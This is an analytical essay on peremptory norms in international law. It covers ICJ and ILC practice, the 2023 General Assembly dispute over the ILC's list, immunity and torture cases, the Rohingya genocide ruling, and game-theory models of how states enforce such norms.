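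The Court has not always been clear about where these duties come from. Pezzano (2026), in *Legal Consequences of Breaches of Peremptory Norms in the ICJ's Advisory Opinions*, traces how the Court tied them to obligations *erga omnes* (those owed to all states) in opinions from 2004 to its 2024 opinion on the occupied Palestinian territory. Judge Higgins objected in 2004 that the *erga omnes* concept concerns who may complain and places no new duties on third states. The Court's 2025 opinion on climate change supports her objection. In that opinion, the Court identified for the first time obligations *erga omnes* that do not come from peremptory norms, and it did not list the three duties among the consequences of breaching those obligations. Pezzano infers that the duties have always come from peremptory norms, which fits the ILC's view.

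### How a state is supposed to claim that a treaty is void

A state could abuse these rules by calling any inconvenient treaty void. The ILC therefore recommends a procedure for such claims in conclusion 21, adapted from the Vienna Convention.

If a new government thinks its predecessor's defence pact obliges it to join a war of aggression, it should notify its ally in writing that it considers the pact void and say what it proposes to do, such as withdraw. The ally then has at least three months to object, or less in cases of special urgency. If the ally does not object, the government may go ahead. Otherwise, the two should look for a solution through negotiation, mediation or any other peaceful means.

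If twelve months pass without a solution, the ally can offer to take the dispute to the ICJ or to another body whose decision would bind both sides. If it makes that offer, the government should not act until the dispute is resolved. Otherwise, the procedure no longer prevents the government from acting. An ally that wants to keep the pact therefore has a reason to make the offer.

But the procedure gives no court jurisdiction, and the ILC says that it does not affect whether the government's measures are lawful. If the ally refuses to go to court, the government withdraws and nobody rules on who was right. The ally can still insist that the pact was valid and that withdrawal broke it, and may retaliate on that basis. If the government refuses the ally's offer to go to court, the procedure, read literally, would require the government to wait indefinitely. When no court can hear the dispute,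 the procedure produces only a delay and a written record of each side's position.

A void treaty creates no duties, yet the ILC says a party cannot excuse itself from performing one simply by declaring it void. If the war starts next month and the government joins in while it waits, it will have committed aggression, and under conclusion 18 it will have no excuse. The urgency exception shortens only the period for objections, not the twelve months that follow. A government that is sure of its legal position would therefore have to refuse to fight without waiting, and accept the risk that it is wrong.

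Conclusion 21 is only a recommendation. The Vienna Convention goes further by letting either side take a dispute over a peremptory norm to the ICJ after twelve months, unless both prefer arbitration. But several parties have made reservations to that clause, and it does not bind states outside the Convention, such as the United States.

### Why the Court could not hear the Congo's case

The Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Rwanda of grave crimes on Congolese territory, including genocide. Both states had joined the Genocide Convention, whose article IX sends disputes to the ICJ, but Rwanda had made a reservation excluding that article. The Congo argued that the reservation was void because it conflicted with a peremptory norm.

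In 2006 the Court rejected the Congo's argument that Rwanda's reservation conflicted with a peremptory norm. The reservation did not affect Rwanda's duty not to commit genocide and excluded only one method of settling disputes about that duty. A conflict would require a peremptory norm obliging states to accept the Court's jurisdiction over genocide, and the Court found none. Judge Koroma also rejected the Congo's argument on this point, but he dissented because he thought the allegations so grave that the Court should have been able to hear them. He added that Rwanda was legally free to consent.

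Tladi (2025), in *Jus Cogens and Reparations*, notes that the Court confirmed the ruling in May 2025, in a case that Sudan brought against the United Arab Emirates under the same convention.

A case can also fail because a state that is not a party to it has not consented to the Court's jurisdiction. In 1989 Australia and Indonesia signed the Timor Gap Treaty, which divided up the oil and gas under the sea off East Timor, a territory that Indonesia had invaded in 1975. Portugal, the former colonial power, sued Australia. Australia told the Court that the treaty would be void if it conflicted with the right of self-determination, but denied that it did. In 1995 the Court agreed with Portugal that the duty to respect self-determination is owed to all states. But it declined to decide the case because it would first have had to judge Indonesia's conduct, and Indonesia had not accepted its jurisdiction.

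### Torture victims and foreign states

State immunity generally bars one state's courts from trying another state without its consent. Victims of torture and war crimes have argued that this rule must give way to the bans on those acts, because the bans are peremptory and immunity is ordinary customary law.

Sulaiman Al-Adsani sued Kuwait in England, alleging that he had been tortured in Kuwait. The English courts dismissed the claim because Kuwait had immunity, so he complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Britain had denied him access to a court. In 2001 he lost by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted that the ban on torture was peremptory, but found no firm basis in treaties, court rulings or other materials for concluding that states had lost their immunity from civil claims over torture. Six of the dissenters said in a joint opinion that a peremptory norm overrides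 any rule without the same status, so Kuwait could not rely on immunity. Two judges in the majority replied that lifting immunity could prove a "Pyrrhic victory", because states need a basic framework for their relations to cooperate against torture.

The majority in this case said only that nobody had shown that the ban on torture removes immunity, not that immunity outranks the ban. Lusted (2020), in *Treaties, Peremptory Norms and International Courts*, therefore goes too far in taking the case as a sign that courts have "declawed" the idea that peremptory norms outrank other law.

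The ICJ gave a fuller explanation in *Germany v. Italy* (2012). Italian courts had allowed claims against Germany for massacres and forced labour during the Second World War. Italy argued that the peremptory rules Germany had broken overrode its immunity. The Court assumed that those rules were peremptory but found no conflict, because immunity is a procedural matter of whether a particular court may hear a claim, while peremptory norms are substantive rules about whether the conduct was lawful. A court that grants immunity does not call a massacre lawful or help to maintain its results. The judges also found that no national courts outside Italy had accepted Italy's argument, apart from some Greek rulings that Greece's special supreme court had since rejected.

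Critics answer that the distinction is artificial. Judge Cançado Trindade, dissenting, dismissed it with "Words, words, words" and asked where the values were. A ban on torture means less to a victim when every available court must turn the claim away, whatever lawyers call the reason. Orakhelashvili, in *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC*, also argues from conclusion 14, which blocks custom that conflicts with a peremptory norm. Since state immunity is a rule of custom, he concludes that it cannot extend to violations of such norms. But the argument works only if the two rules conflict, which the Court denied.

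Tladi takes a middle position. He accepts the distinction for the jurisdiction of international courts, as in the Congo's case, but is less willing to apply it to immunity, which he thinks is more closely connected to the underlying wrong. His view has some merit, because an international court has no authority until states grant it some, whereas a national court often already has authority over a claim and immunity takes it away.

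As special rapporteur, Tladi proposed that immunity for official acts should not apply to offences that peremptory norms prohibit. According to Orakhelashvili, only a minority in the ILC opposed this. The ILC nevertheless left the question open, which Orakhelashvili treats as a refusal to endorse the ICJ. It looks more like an agreement to set the dispute aside, since the commentary says that the conclusions do not address immunity, and Tladi himself backed a neutral clause because he feared that complete silence would suggest there were no exceptions.

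The Court's reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms, since a rule that stops an Italian judge from hearing a claim against Germany does not permit massacres. But the rule can leave victims with an undisputed right and nowhere to enforce it. Italy's constitutional court later refused to let the rule block the victims' claims, but it relied on the Italian constitution.

### Has a court ever struck down a treaty?

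Lawyers usually cite *Aloeboetoe v. Suriname* (1993). Soldiers in Suriname had killed seven members of the Saramaka, a people descended from escaped slaves. Suriname accepted responsibility, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had to decide on compensation. One argument relied on a 1762 agreement with the Dutch as proof that the Saramaka were entitled to live by their own laws. In the same agreement, the Saramaka had promised to capture other escaped slaves and return them. The judges did not decide whether the agreement was a treaty, but said that if it was, it would now be void because it contradicted a later peremptory norm. They still used Saramaka custom to identify the victims' heirs.

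The ILC's commentary describes only one other ruling on a treaty's validity. Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia, challenged a provision in the statute of the Special Court for Sierra Leone that denied immunity to officials. In 2004 the court found no conflict with a peremptory norm and applied the provision. The first ruling concerned an agreement that might have been void if it was a treaty, and neither ruling struck down a treaty between two states. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, whom Lusted quotes, wrote that the doctrine had never had its proper effect of nullifying a treaty. Tladi calls its application by international courts, as opposed to mere mention, "almost non-existent".

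Governments have been more willing to make such claims, usually about other governments' treaties. In December 1979, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the US State Department's legal adviser wrote that the Soviet-Afghan treaty would be void if it supported the intervention. In the 1960s the Netherlands cited the 1938 Munich agreement, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, as a rare example of a treaty contrary to international public order.

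Judges can also avoid declaring a treaty void, because under Conclusion 20 they should interpret other rules consistently with peremptory norms wherever possible. In 2016 the EU's highest court considered a trade agreement with Morocco, which controls most of Western Sahara. The court cited the right of self-determination and read the agreement as not covering that territory, so the agreement survived. Cases like this keep the number of invalidated treaties low even when a peremptory norm has affected the outcome.

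The ILC says the record is thin because states generally don't make treaties that conflict with peremptory norms. The rule may deter them, as Cassese thought it "perhaps" had, or they may never have wanted such treaties. Lusted objects that deterrence is very difficult to prove, and she is right. The best evidence would be drafts that legal advisers stopped, and those mostly stay in government files.

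For torture, slavery and genocide, the second explanation is more plausible. A government that wants to torture prisoners gains little from making a treaty about it, since the treaty would mostly serve as evidence against that government. Governments that plan a crime together also have little use for a pact enforceable in court. In October 1956 Britain, France and Israel signed a secret protocol at Sèvres, near Paris, under which Israel would attack Egypt and the other two would intervene, pretending to separate the sides. The British prime minister tried to have every copy destroyed because he feared exposure, and a rule that made the protocol void would hardly have worried him more.

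Deterrence is more plausible for treaties about conquered land, because a state that gives up territory or buys drilling rights needs the deal to hold after both governments have changed. Orakhelashvili gives the example of a settlement that would transfer occupied Ukrainian land to Russia. Peremptory norms would put its validity in doubt, and he expects officials who want a deal to resent that. Their resentment would be a sign that the rule matters to them.

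Even there, the rule does not always deter. Australia and Indonesia signed the Timor Gap Treaty because there was oil under the sea, although they had good reason to know that the treaty was legally doubtful. No court ever ruled on whether it was valid. The treaty lost its basis when the East Timorese voted for independence in 1999 and Indonesia withdrew.

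## Who decides which norms are peremptory and what they forbid?

States decide which norms are peremptory by accepting them as such, but they have no procedure for announcing a decision. Expert bodies draw up lists, and courts declare additional norms peremptory. Governments then agree, object or say nothing. The annex to the International Law Commission's 2022 conclusions is the closest thing to an official list, and governments argued about it at the United Nations for over a year.

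### A list that skipped the test

The ILC never applied its own test to the eight norms in the annex, and its members argued for years about whether to have a list at all. Tladi (2024), in *The UN ILC's Draft Conclusions on the Peremptory Norms*, recalls that as special rapporteur he raised the question in each of his first four reports, and the other members disagreed every time. He worried that a list would shift attention from the method to the status of particular norms. Michael Wood, a British member who opposed the list, warned in 2019 that governments would inevitably contest it and that the rest of the text would be easier to accept without it.

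The annex presents its eight norms only as ones that the International Law Commission (ILC) had "previously referred to" as peremptory. According to Tladi, the phrase was meant to reassure members who doubted that all eight qualified. Read strictly, the annex just states which norms the ILC's earlier publications had called peremptory. In May 2022, the ILC's drafting committee kept the list. It saw only two options, keeping the list almost unchanged or deleting it, because any attempt to expand or explain it would in effect have meant deleting it.

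Governments had already criticised the list in written comments, which Arcari (2024) collects in *Divisive Jus Cogens Reloaded*. The Netherlands saw "no added value" in it, Russia called it "unconvincing and contradictory", and the United States thought it inconsistent with the recognised standard for identifying such norms. *One step forward two steps back*, published on Völkerrechtsblog, calls the self-contradiction "hard to overlook".

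The critics are right about the contradiction, but the norms could still pass the test that the ILC skipped. The ban on genocide would pass easily. Self-determination and the "basic rules" of humanitarian law are less certain to pass, partly because it is unclear what one would be testing. The ILC's disclaimers were also never likely to work. As governments knew, a judge who needs authority for calling a norm peremptory will cite the annex despite the modest purpose stated in the commentary.

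### Six governments break the silence

The ILC asked the General Assembly to take note of its conclusions and to commend them to states and to anyone else who might have to apply them. The request went to the Sixth Committee, the Assembly's legal committee, in which every member state sits. The committee traditionally works by consensus, so a handful of governments can delay a text.

Tladi's account of what followed describes the reception of his own project and relies partly on what people told him about closed negotiations. He reports that most objectors accepted the method. Only Armenia rejected it outright, arguing that peremptory norms rest on moral law, not state practice. The United States, one of the harshest critics of the whole text, wanted to keep the conclusion that sets out the two-step test. Israel accepted the framework but thought the ILC had misstated how much evidence the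 second step requires.

Some governments also disliked the reference to fundamental values and the suggestion that peremptory norms limit the Security Council. Those complaints faded as the talks went on, and the argument narrowed to the annex, especially self-determination. The most vocal delegations at the first meeting included Israel, Morocco, China and Cameroon, which all have a territorial stake in the issue. Israel faces self-determination claims from Palestinians, Morocco from Sahrawis in Western Sahara, China from Tibetans, and Cameroon from English-speaking separatists.

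Matúš Košuth of Slovakia, who coordinated the negotiations, started from a standard draft. The United States and Morocco wanted the Assembly to mention the "divergent views" of states and not to attach the conclusions to its resolution. The United States also wanted to delete the paragraph commending the conclusions. Australia proposed a compromise: the Assembly would attach the conclusions but would not mention the annex. The United States and Britain eventually accepted it.

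Košuth put the Australian text under a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless a government objects before a deadline. China, Morocco and Cameroon objected because of the annex, and Russia objected on other grounds. South Africa and Sierra Leone supported the resolution but then objected too, because they wanted to keep their original, stronger position if the talks reopened. The Assembly put the matter off until its next session.

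Tladi stresses that only four states really opposed the text, that all four are accused of violating norms on the list, and that four objections are far too few to strip a norm of peremptory status. He is right about the last point, but the count is little evidence of support for the list, because the other governments kept silent about a compromise that avoided mentioning it. His older evidence is better, since no state protested in 2001 when the ILC named self-determination among the peremptory norms in its work on state responsibility. Even so, governments have less reason to protest about a passage in a long commentary than about a one-page list.

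### The resolution of December 2023

A year later the Sixth Committee approved a text without a vote, and the General Assembly adopted it on 7 December 2023 as resolution 78/109. In it the Assembly "welcomes the conclusion of the work" of the International Law Commission and "takes note" of the conclusions, the annex and the commentaries. It also takes note of "the range of comments and observations" that governments had made. The Assembly did not commend the conclusions to anyone, encourage their circulation or attach them to the resolution.

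Each side got part of what it wanted. Opponents of the annex got their objections into the record on the same footing as the conclusions, and supporters got a resolution that mentions the annex, which the Australian compromise would have left out.

Ten delegations, not including the United States, explained their positions afterwards, and the United Nations' *Upholding Tradition of Consensus, Sixth Committee Concludes Seventy-Eighth Session* summarises their statements. India agreed that peremptory norms outrank other rules but had asked for the list to be removed, because some of the norms on it have no settled definition and states disagree about how they apply. China said that the test for a peremptory norm should be at least as hard to meet as the test for ordinary custom. Morocco stood by its earlier objections and complained that the International Law Commission had worked in "record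 time" and had added the rules of humanitarian law without unanimous support. Britain called the resolution a "fair balance" but maintained that the Commission's conclusions "do not in all respects reflect current law or practice".

Argentina regretted that self-determination was on the list. It said it did not reject the right, but that the right belongs only to peoples under foreign subjugation, domination and exploitation. Argentina claims the Falkland Islands, whose inhabitants voted almost unanimously in 2013 to remain a British territory, so it has an interest in a definition that excludes the islanders.

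Mexico's representative was the angriest. He said, "In the Sixth Committee's practice, we have never seen such a watered-down resolution," and dissociated his country from the consensus. Lebanon had also read out a joint statement by Mexico and sixteen other delegations, which the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Sixth Committee* (2023) lists. They objected to a procedure that turned the opposition of "a vocal minority" into the general will.

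Mexico's criticism of the resolution was fair, though a stronger resolution would have changed little in law. Tladi himself says that commending the conclusions would not have made them any more binding. He worries more that ILC members may now avoid any subject that could offend a government willing to block consensus.

The 2023 speeches also suggest that governments agree less about the method than Tladi's account implies. China objected to the test rather than the list. Saudi Arabia went further and said that all states must accept a norm before it can have legal effect, which would give every government a veto over new peremptory norms. Hardly anyone disputes that states' acceptance creates these norms, but governments disagree about how much acceptance is needed.

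### Aggression and self-defence

Argentina's position shows that a government can accept a norm and still deny that it applies to a particular case. In practice, these disputes matter more than disputes about which norms belong on the list, because hardly any government will argue that aggression, torture or genocide is permissible, but many will deny that their own actions count as any of these.

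Aggression is the hardest of the three to define. The UN Charter contains a general ban on the use of force between states and preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. The ILC listed only the ban on aggression, so a minor border skirmish could violate the Charter without violating the listed norm. Arcari reports that Austria, one of the few governments that wanted to keep the list, thought the listed norm too narrow. Tladi thinks that calling the narrower ban peremptory leaves open whether the wider one is too.

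A state that defends itself does not derogate from the ban on aggression, because the ban does not cover self-defence. The scope of the ban therefore depends on what counts as self-defence. Governments disagree about whether a state may strike before an attack begins, and about whether an attack by an armed group justifies entering the country that shelters it. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished nuclear reactor near Baghdad and called this self-defence against a future attack. The Security Council unanimously condemned the bombing, but states still use the argument for striking first to justify force.

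In 1974 the General Assembly tried to settle what counts as aggression by adopting a definition that lists acts such as invasion, bombardment and blockade. But the definition left the Security Council free to decide that a listed act was not aggression in the circumstances, or that an unlisted act was. This discretion helped to get the definition adopted, and it returned the hard cases to a body in which five states have a veto.

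### What American lawyers did with the word "severe"

The definition of torture is much tighter. Under the United Nations convention against torture (1984), torture means severe physical or mental pain or suffering that an official intentionally inflicts, or allows someone else to inflict, for a purpose such as getting information. The convention accepts no emergency as a justification, not even war. A government that wants to use harsh methods and still claim to obey the ban therefore has to argue that those methods don't meet the definition.

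In August 2002, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits, told the White House in a memorandum that physical pain was torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". The office took this standard from American statutes on health benefits, which use severe pain as one sign of a medical emergency. It also advised that mental harm had to last for months or years, and that an interrogator who knew he would cause severe pain did not commit torture unless causing it was his precise aim. In a second memorandum that day, the office approved a set of techniques for use on one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, which simulates drowning.

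Formally, the memoranda interpreted the American statute that implements the convention, and nobody in Washington claimed that the United States could opt out of the ban on torture. The ban remained an official American commitment while interrogators did things that most other governments would call torture.

The limited correction came from within the same government. After the first memorandum leaked in 2004, the Justice Department withdrew it and issued a replacement that began by calling torture abhorrent. But the lawyers added in a footnote that the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would have been the same under the new standard. In 2009 President Obama told interrogators to stop relying on the office's opinions from those years. The International Court of Justice never had a chance to rule because the United States, when it joined the convention, had opted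 out of the clause on the Court's jurisdiction.

### Proving an intent to destroy

Since 1948, states have agreed on a definition of genocide that requires an intent to destroy a protected group, in whole or in part. Killing thousands of people without that intent is not genocide. Governments seldom put that intent in writing, so judges usually have to infer it from conduct. The ICJ will do this only if no other inference is reasonable.

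Critics long suspected that no state would ever be found to have committed genocide under such a test, because a government can nearly always name another aim, such as defeating rebels or driving people off the land. In 2007 the Court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica but held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent it and to punish those who did it. In 2015 it rejected the genocide claims that Croatia and Serbia brought against each other.

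On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled for the first time that a state had committed genocide. By nine votes to six, it found Myanmar responsible for genocide against the Rohingya in the military operations of 2016 and 2017, in the case the Gambia brought in 2019. The judges kept the old test but explained that an intent to destroy a group can coexist with other aims, so a military objective does not by itself rule out such intent (Mail & Guardian, *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling*, 2026).

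Myanmar argued that it had been fighting terrorists. According to Regan's *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority*, the Court answered that the army had not distinguished between militants and civilians. The Court gave particular weight to widespread sexual violence, extreme violence against children, and attacks on people already fleeing to Bangladesh. The attacks on fleeing people are hard to explain if the aim was only to make the Rohingya leave. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) notes that the judges considered and rejected forced displacement as an alternative explanation.

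Myanmar must make reparations, help refugees return safely, and report to the Court within two years on what it has done. The Court did not set a sum for the reparations, and it dismissed a separate claim that Myanmar had incited private individuals to commit genocide. The judgment binds both states and neither can appeal, but only the Security Council could try to enforce it.

The ruling matters well beyond Myanmar because it makes it harder for a government to excuse its conduct by citing another aim. The same issue arises in South Africa's case against Israel over Gaza. Israel denies genocide, and the last written submission is not due until May 2029. But the Court could rule in Myanmar's case only because Myanmar, unlike Rwanda, had accepted its jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention.

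### One sentence on self-determination

Courts can also influence which norms count as peremptory, because a ruling from The Hague is easier to cite than the opinions of nearly two hundred governments.

In July 2024 the ICJ gave a non-binding advisory opinion on Israel's policies in the occupied Palestinian territory. The judges found, by eleven votes to four, that Israel's continued presence there was unlawful. In a single sentence, they also said for the first time that the right to self-determination is a peremptory norm, but they limited the statement to "cases of foreign occupation such as the present case". The Court had previously only called the right an essential principle and said that states owe respect for it to all other states.

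Atul Alexander complains in *Right to Self-Determination, Jus Cogens and Semantics in International Court of Justice* (Cambridge Core blog, 2024) that the judges did not explain how they had identified the norm or what it contains, and that they drew the legal consequences from obligations *erga omnes* rather than from the norm's peremptory status.

Tladi, by then a judge at the Court, tried to supply the missing reasoning in a separate declaration. By his count, five of the 86 states that commented on the ILC's conclusions in 2022 questioned the peremptory status of self-determination: Israel, the United States, Estonia, Britain and Morocco. Arcari questions whether the remaining majority is "representative", because in his view the five belong to an important part of the international community.

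That objection is weaker than it sounds, because the ILC's standard gives no extra weight to powerful states, and other states can represent Europe, Africa and the Middle East without Estonia, Morocco and Israel. Arcari's stronger argument is that several governments took a very flexible view of the right in the proceedings themselves. Fiji, for example, called it a "relative right" that states must balance against others, including Israel's security. If governments think that a people's right can wait for negotiations, they may not accept it as a norm that no agreement can set aside.

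Arcari thinks the Court may have written its odd sentence to answer that argument. The judges said elsewhere that an occupying power cannot attach conditions to the Palestinians' right, and that Israel could not use the Oslo Accords, its 1990s agreements with the Palestinians, to annex land or stay permanently. They interpreted the accords consistently with that right, as the ILC recommends, instead of calling them void.

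Arcari mainly criticizes the Court's qualification about foreign occupation. A peremptory norm is supposed to apply universally, but the Court seemed to describe one that is peremptory in some situations and perhaps ordinary in others, which he calls self-determination "à la carte". If a government denied a people any share in power because of their race, without any foreign army present, the right to self-determination would apply, but on a literal reading of the Court's sentence it would not be peremptory. Other states might then have no duty to refuse to recognize the results.

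The example is less troubling than Arcari suggests, since the ban on apartheid is also peremptory and would trigger that duty. But that ban would not protect the people's claim to decide their own political status, which could then be open to bargaining. Tladi reads the qualification as confined to the question before the Court, with no implication for other situations. Judge Xue Hanqin thought the qualification unnecessary, because the Palestinians' right is peremptory on general grounds rather than because of the particular features of Israel's occupation.

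Whether or not the Court chose the phrase carefully, the General Assembly repeated it almost word for word in a September 2024 resolution, which passed by 124 votes to 14, with 43 abstentions. A vote by governments is better evidence of what states accept than a sentence from the Court. But the resolution also demanded that Israel leave the territory within a year, and many governments were probably voting on that demand rather than on the phrase.

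### A ban on wrecking the climate

In a 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a peremptory norm forbids human conduct that may irreversibly damage the "interdependence and vital balance of the common ecosystem" on which life depends. No international court had said this before. Two years earlier, in a case about pollution from a metal smelter in the Peruvian town of La Oroya, the same court had called only for the "progressive recognition" of such a ban. Three judges, including the court's president, dissented on this point in 2025.

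The majority reasoned that nobody can enjoy a right to life or health on an uninhabitable planet, so states must have a duty not to destroy the conditions for life. In its view, that duty would be ineffective if states could release each other from it by treaty. The majority added that the duty contradicts no existing law and that treaties, United Nations resolutions and regional rulings show a growing consensus.

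In Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis*, Markus Gehring welcomes the result but concedes that the court did not follow the ILC's method. He suggests interpreting the requirement of acceptance "more dynamically" when human survival is at stake. He also cites support from Vanuatu, Burkina Faso, Kiribati, Panama, Ghana and others, which argued or suggested in separate ICJ proceedings that some climate norms may be peremptory.

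Gehring's list shows how far the norm still is from peremptory status. El Salvador only asked whether a right to a healthy environment was becoming peremptory, other states spoke only of what "may" be peremptory, and the list includes no large emitter. He acknowledges that several states openly denied that climate norms have this status. The argument from effectiveness is also too broad, because almost any important rule would work better if states could not contract out of it.

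The ICJ did not follow the Inter-American Court in its own climate opinion a few weeks later. For now, the Inter-American Court's finding is a claim that states may or may not accept. It will carry most weight in Latin America, where national judges often follow that court. Elsewhere, it may be most useful to campaigners and small states that want to quote it.

### Does it help to leave a norm vague?

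Diplomats have a reasonable case for leaving norms vague, because governments can endorse a norm even when they disagree about what it covers. The endorsement has some value, since a government that has accepted the ban on torture has to justify its conduct in the ban's terms, and critics can challenge it on those terms. The American lawyers of 2002 had to borrow a standard from health-benefit statutes, and this strained reasoning made their memorandum hard to defend once it became public. If the ILC had tried to define all eight norms, it probably would not have produced a list.

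Opponents of this view argue that such agreement means little, because each government accepts its own version of the norm, with an exception for itself. Argentina's version of self-determination excludes the Falklands, and a state planning an attack can adopt a version of self-defence that permits the attack.

The fight over the annex doesn't fully fit either view. Contrary to the diplomats' argument, self-determination caused the most trouble, although it is among the vaguest norms on the list. Vagueness seems to reassure governments while they expect to interpret a norm themselves. Once they think a court may interpret it for them, an undefined right becomes a risk, especially to a state with a province that may want to secede. Torture is a problem for the opposing view, because lawyers found ways around its definition even though it is one of the most exact in the field. Better drafting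 can reduce the available excuses, but any workable definition will include a word like "severe" that requires judgment to apply.

The Rohingya case suggests that who interprets a norm matters more than how precisely it is worded. The definition of genocide had not changed since 1948, but Myanmar could no longer rely on its explanation after judges with jurisdiction over it examined the evidence and rejected that explanation, even though they took seven years and six of them disagreed. Where no such body exists, the second view is mostly right, and a vague norm favours any state strong enough to act on its own reading. That describes the ban on aggression fairly well, because the Security Council is supposed to decide what counts as aggression, and each of its five permanent members can veto a finding against itself.

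## Why would states keep a norm that nobody can enforce?

A court that rules against its own government, as Germany's Federal Constitutional Court sometimes does, has no soldiers to send if the government ignores the ruling. In 1952 the United States Supreme Court held that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Truman commanded the army and thought the judges were wrong, but he gave the mills back.

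In *Law for States*, Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) argue that international law shares this weakness with constitutional law, and so is less peculiar than its critics think. The state enforces ordinary domestic law, so a driver who ignores enough parking fines will eventually lose the car. But constitutional law and international law regulate the state itself, and no stronger power can make it comply. James Madison, who helped to write the American constitution, called written limits on power "parchment barriers" and expected majorities to violate them. He hoped instead to divide power among officials who would resist one another's encroachments out of self-interest.

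Goldsmith and Levinson don't claim that constitutional or international law works well. They point out that American courts rarely oppose what a national majority firmly wants, so officials often obey rules they had little wish to break. But populous American states accept that small ones have as many senators, and popular presidents leave office after two terms, even though these rules work against their interests.

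Norms may be harder to uphold between states than within one country. Governments usually differ more in their interests and values than groups within a country do, which makes it harder for them to agree on what counts as a violation and to act on it. By that reasoning, states are more likely to keep a short list of bans on conduct that nearly everyone condemns than a long code.

Constitutional and international law also differ in whose cooperation a violator needs. A president who defies a court needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers to go along with him, and they live under the constitution he is breaking. A government that invades its neighbour needs only its own people to cooperate, and the people it harms have no part in its army or its elections. Keeping states to international law therefore depends much more on outsiders, who need a reason to get involved.

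### When bystanders act together

Weingast (1997) argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that officials respect citizens' rights when it is in their own interest, which depends on whether citizens will resist a violation together. Citizens struggle to coordinate this because their situations differ and nobody wants to resist alone. If everyone knows about a limit, citizens can use it to decide when to act.

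An invented example shows how this could work between states. A strong state attacks a small neighbour while two middling states, Arden and Belmark, look on. They can stop the attack only by acting together. In a normal year, Arden gets a payoff of 8 if it stands aside and 7 if it helps the victim. If the attack succeeds, the ban on conquest collapses, and Arden will be attacked next year with probability *q*, which would cut its payoff that year from 8 to 2. Arden gives next year's payoffs a weight of 0.9.

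Suppose that Arden expects Belmark to help, so that Arden's own choice decides whether the ban survives. Helping costs Arden 1 now. Standing aside exposes it to a loss of 6 next year with probability *q*, which is worth 0.9 × 6*q* today. Arden therefore helps if

1 ≤ 0.9 × 6*q*,

or if *q* is at least about 0.19. Arden doesn't have to care about the victim or believe that it is next in line. A chance of roughly one in five is enough, and a smaller one would do if the damage lasted longer than a year.

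But if Belmark stays at home, Arden's help is wasted because the ban collapses anyway. Let *r* be the probability that Belmark helps. Arden's condition becomes 1 ≤ 0.9 × 6*qr*. If *q* is 0.3, Arden helps only if it thinks Belmark is at least 62 per cent likely to help, and Belmark makes the same calculation about Arden. Faced with the same danger, they may both help or both stand aside, depending on what each expects of the other. In either case, neither would regret its choice given what the other did.

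A clear prohibition matters here because if the rule is that no state may annex another's land, Arden and Belmark can both see when to act, and each knows that the other can see it. A rule against "excessive pressure" would leave them guessing. A potential attacker that expects them to act together has good reason not to attack, so the rule can work without anyone having to fight to uphold it.

It also explains why governments argue so hard that their wars are not aggression. An attacker's self-defence argument can work without convincing Arden, as long as it makes Arden doubt how Belmark will react.

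The example overstates each bystander's influence by making its help decisive. With nearly two hundred states in the world, most governments can reasonably think that their own help will make no difference, and so leave the burden to others. The attacker can also offer Belmark cheap oil to stay out.

### Punishing a wrong done to someone else

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) study why anyone would accept a loss to punish a wrong done to someone else. Their model has a seller and two buyers who care nothing about each other. The seller can sometimes save money by delivering something worse than what a buyer believes was promised. A boycott by one buyer is too small a loss to deter the seller, but a boycott by both would work.

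The buyers have different, private ideas of what counts as cheating, so neither can tell when the other has a fair complaint. Hadfield and Weingast add an institution that has no power to punish and only announces whether a delivery was wrongful. They show that each buyer may then join a boycott on the other's behalf, because if one refuses, everyone concludes that joint boycotts are over and the buyer who refused loses its own protection.

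This works only if each buyer agrees with the institution's verdicts often enough to make joining a boycott worthwhile. Buyers who would often be cheated without protection will accept more verdicts they disagree with. If states behave similarly, a small state that fears invasion should support the ICJ's reading of a norm even if it would have drawn the line elsewhere, while a powerful state should insist on a reading close to its own. Morocco and Cameroon opposed the ILC's list of norms although neither is a great power. On self-determination, each expects to be the accused rather than the victim, so the verdicts offer it little protection.

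The model is less convincing for large groups. With two buyers, a single refusal ends the arrangement. In a large group, some states will stay out of any boycott, so the others learn much less from one more refusal, and each government has less reason to take part.

### What a violator stands to lose

*Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro 2011) describes how a community can enforce its rules by denying a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation and membership. Medieval Iceland did this, and modern states do it even in routine matters such as the post. If a member of the Universal Postal Union fails to meet its obligations, the other members may stop carrying its mail. Hathaway and Shapiro think that critics who look for an international police force and find none have missed most of the enforcement that exists.

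Whether exclusion deters a government depends on what it would gain from a breach. Suppose that the breach brings a single gain, *g*. Other states detect it with probability *p*, and from the next period onwards they permanently deny the violator benefits worth *c* per period. The government gives a payoff one period away a weight of δ (the Greek letter delta, here a number between 0 and 1), a payoff two periods away a weight of δ², and so on. If the others detect the breach, its losses are worth

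δ*c* + δ²*c* + δ³*c* + … = δ*c*/(1 − δ).

Because detection is uncertain, the expected loss is *p* times this amount. A government that cares only about these payoffs therefore complies if

*g* ≤ *p*δ*c*/(1 − δ).

If *p* is 0.8, δ is 0.9 and *c* is 2, a state loses 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18 from permanent exclusion, so its expected loss is 0.8 × 18 = 14.4. The threat deters violations that would gain the state up to 14.4, about seven times what it loses from a single period of exclusion.

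Most of that deterrence comes from the assumption that exclusion never ends. If the other states lose interest after five periods, exclusion deters gains only up to about 5.9 with the same figures. The condition also assumes *c* is fixed, but other governments decide how much to withdraw. Each loses something by cutting off a trading partner, so each would prefer the others to do it. Outcasting therefore needs the same mutual confidence that Arden and Belmark needed.

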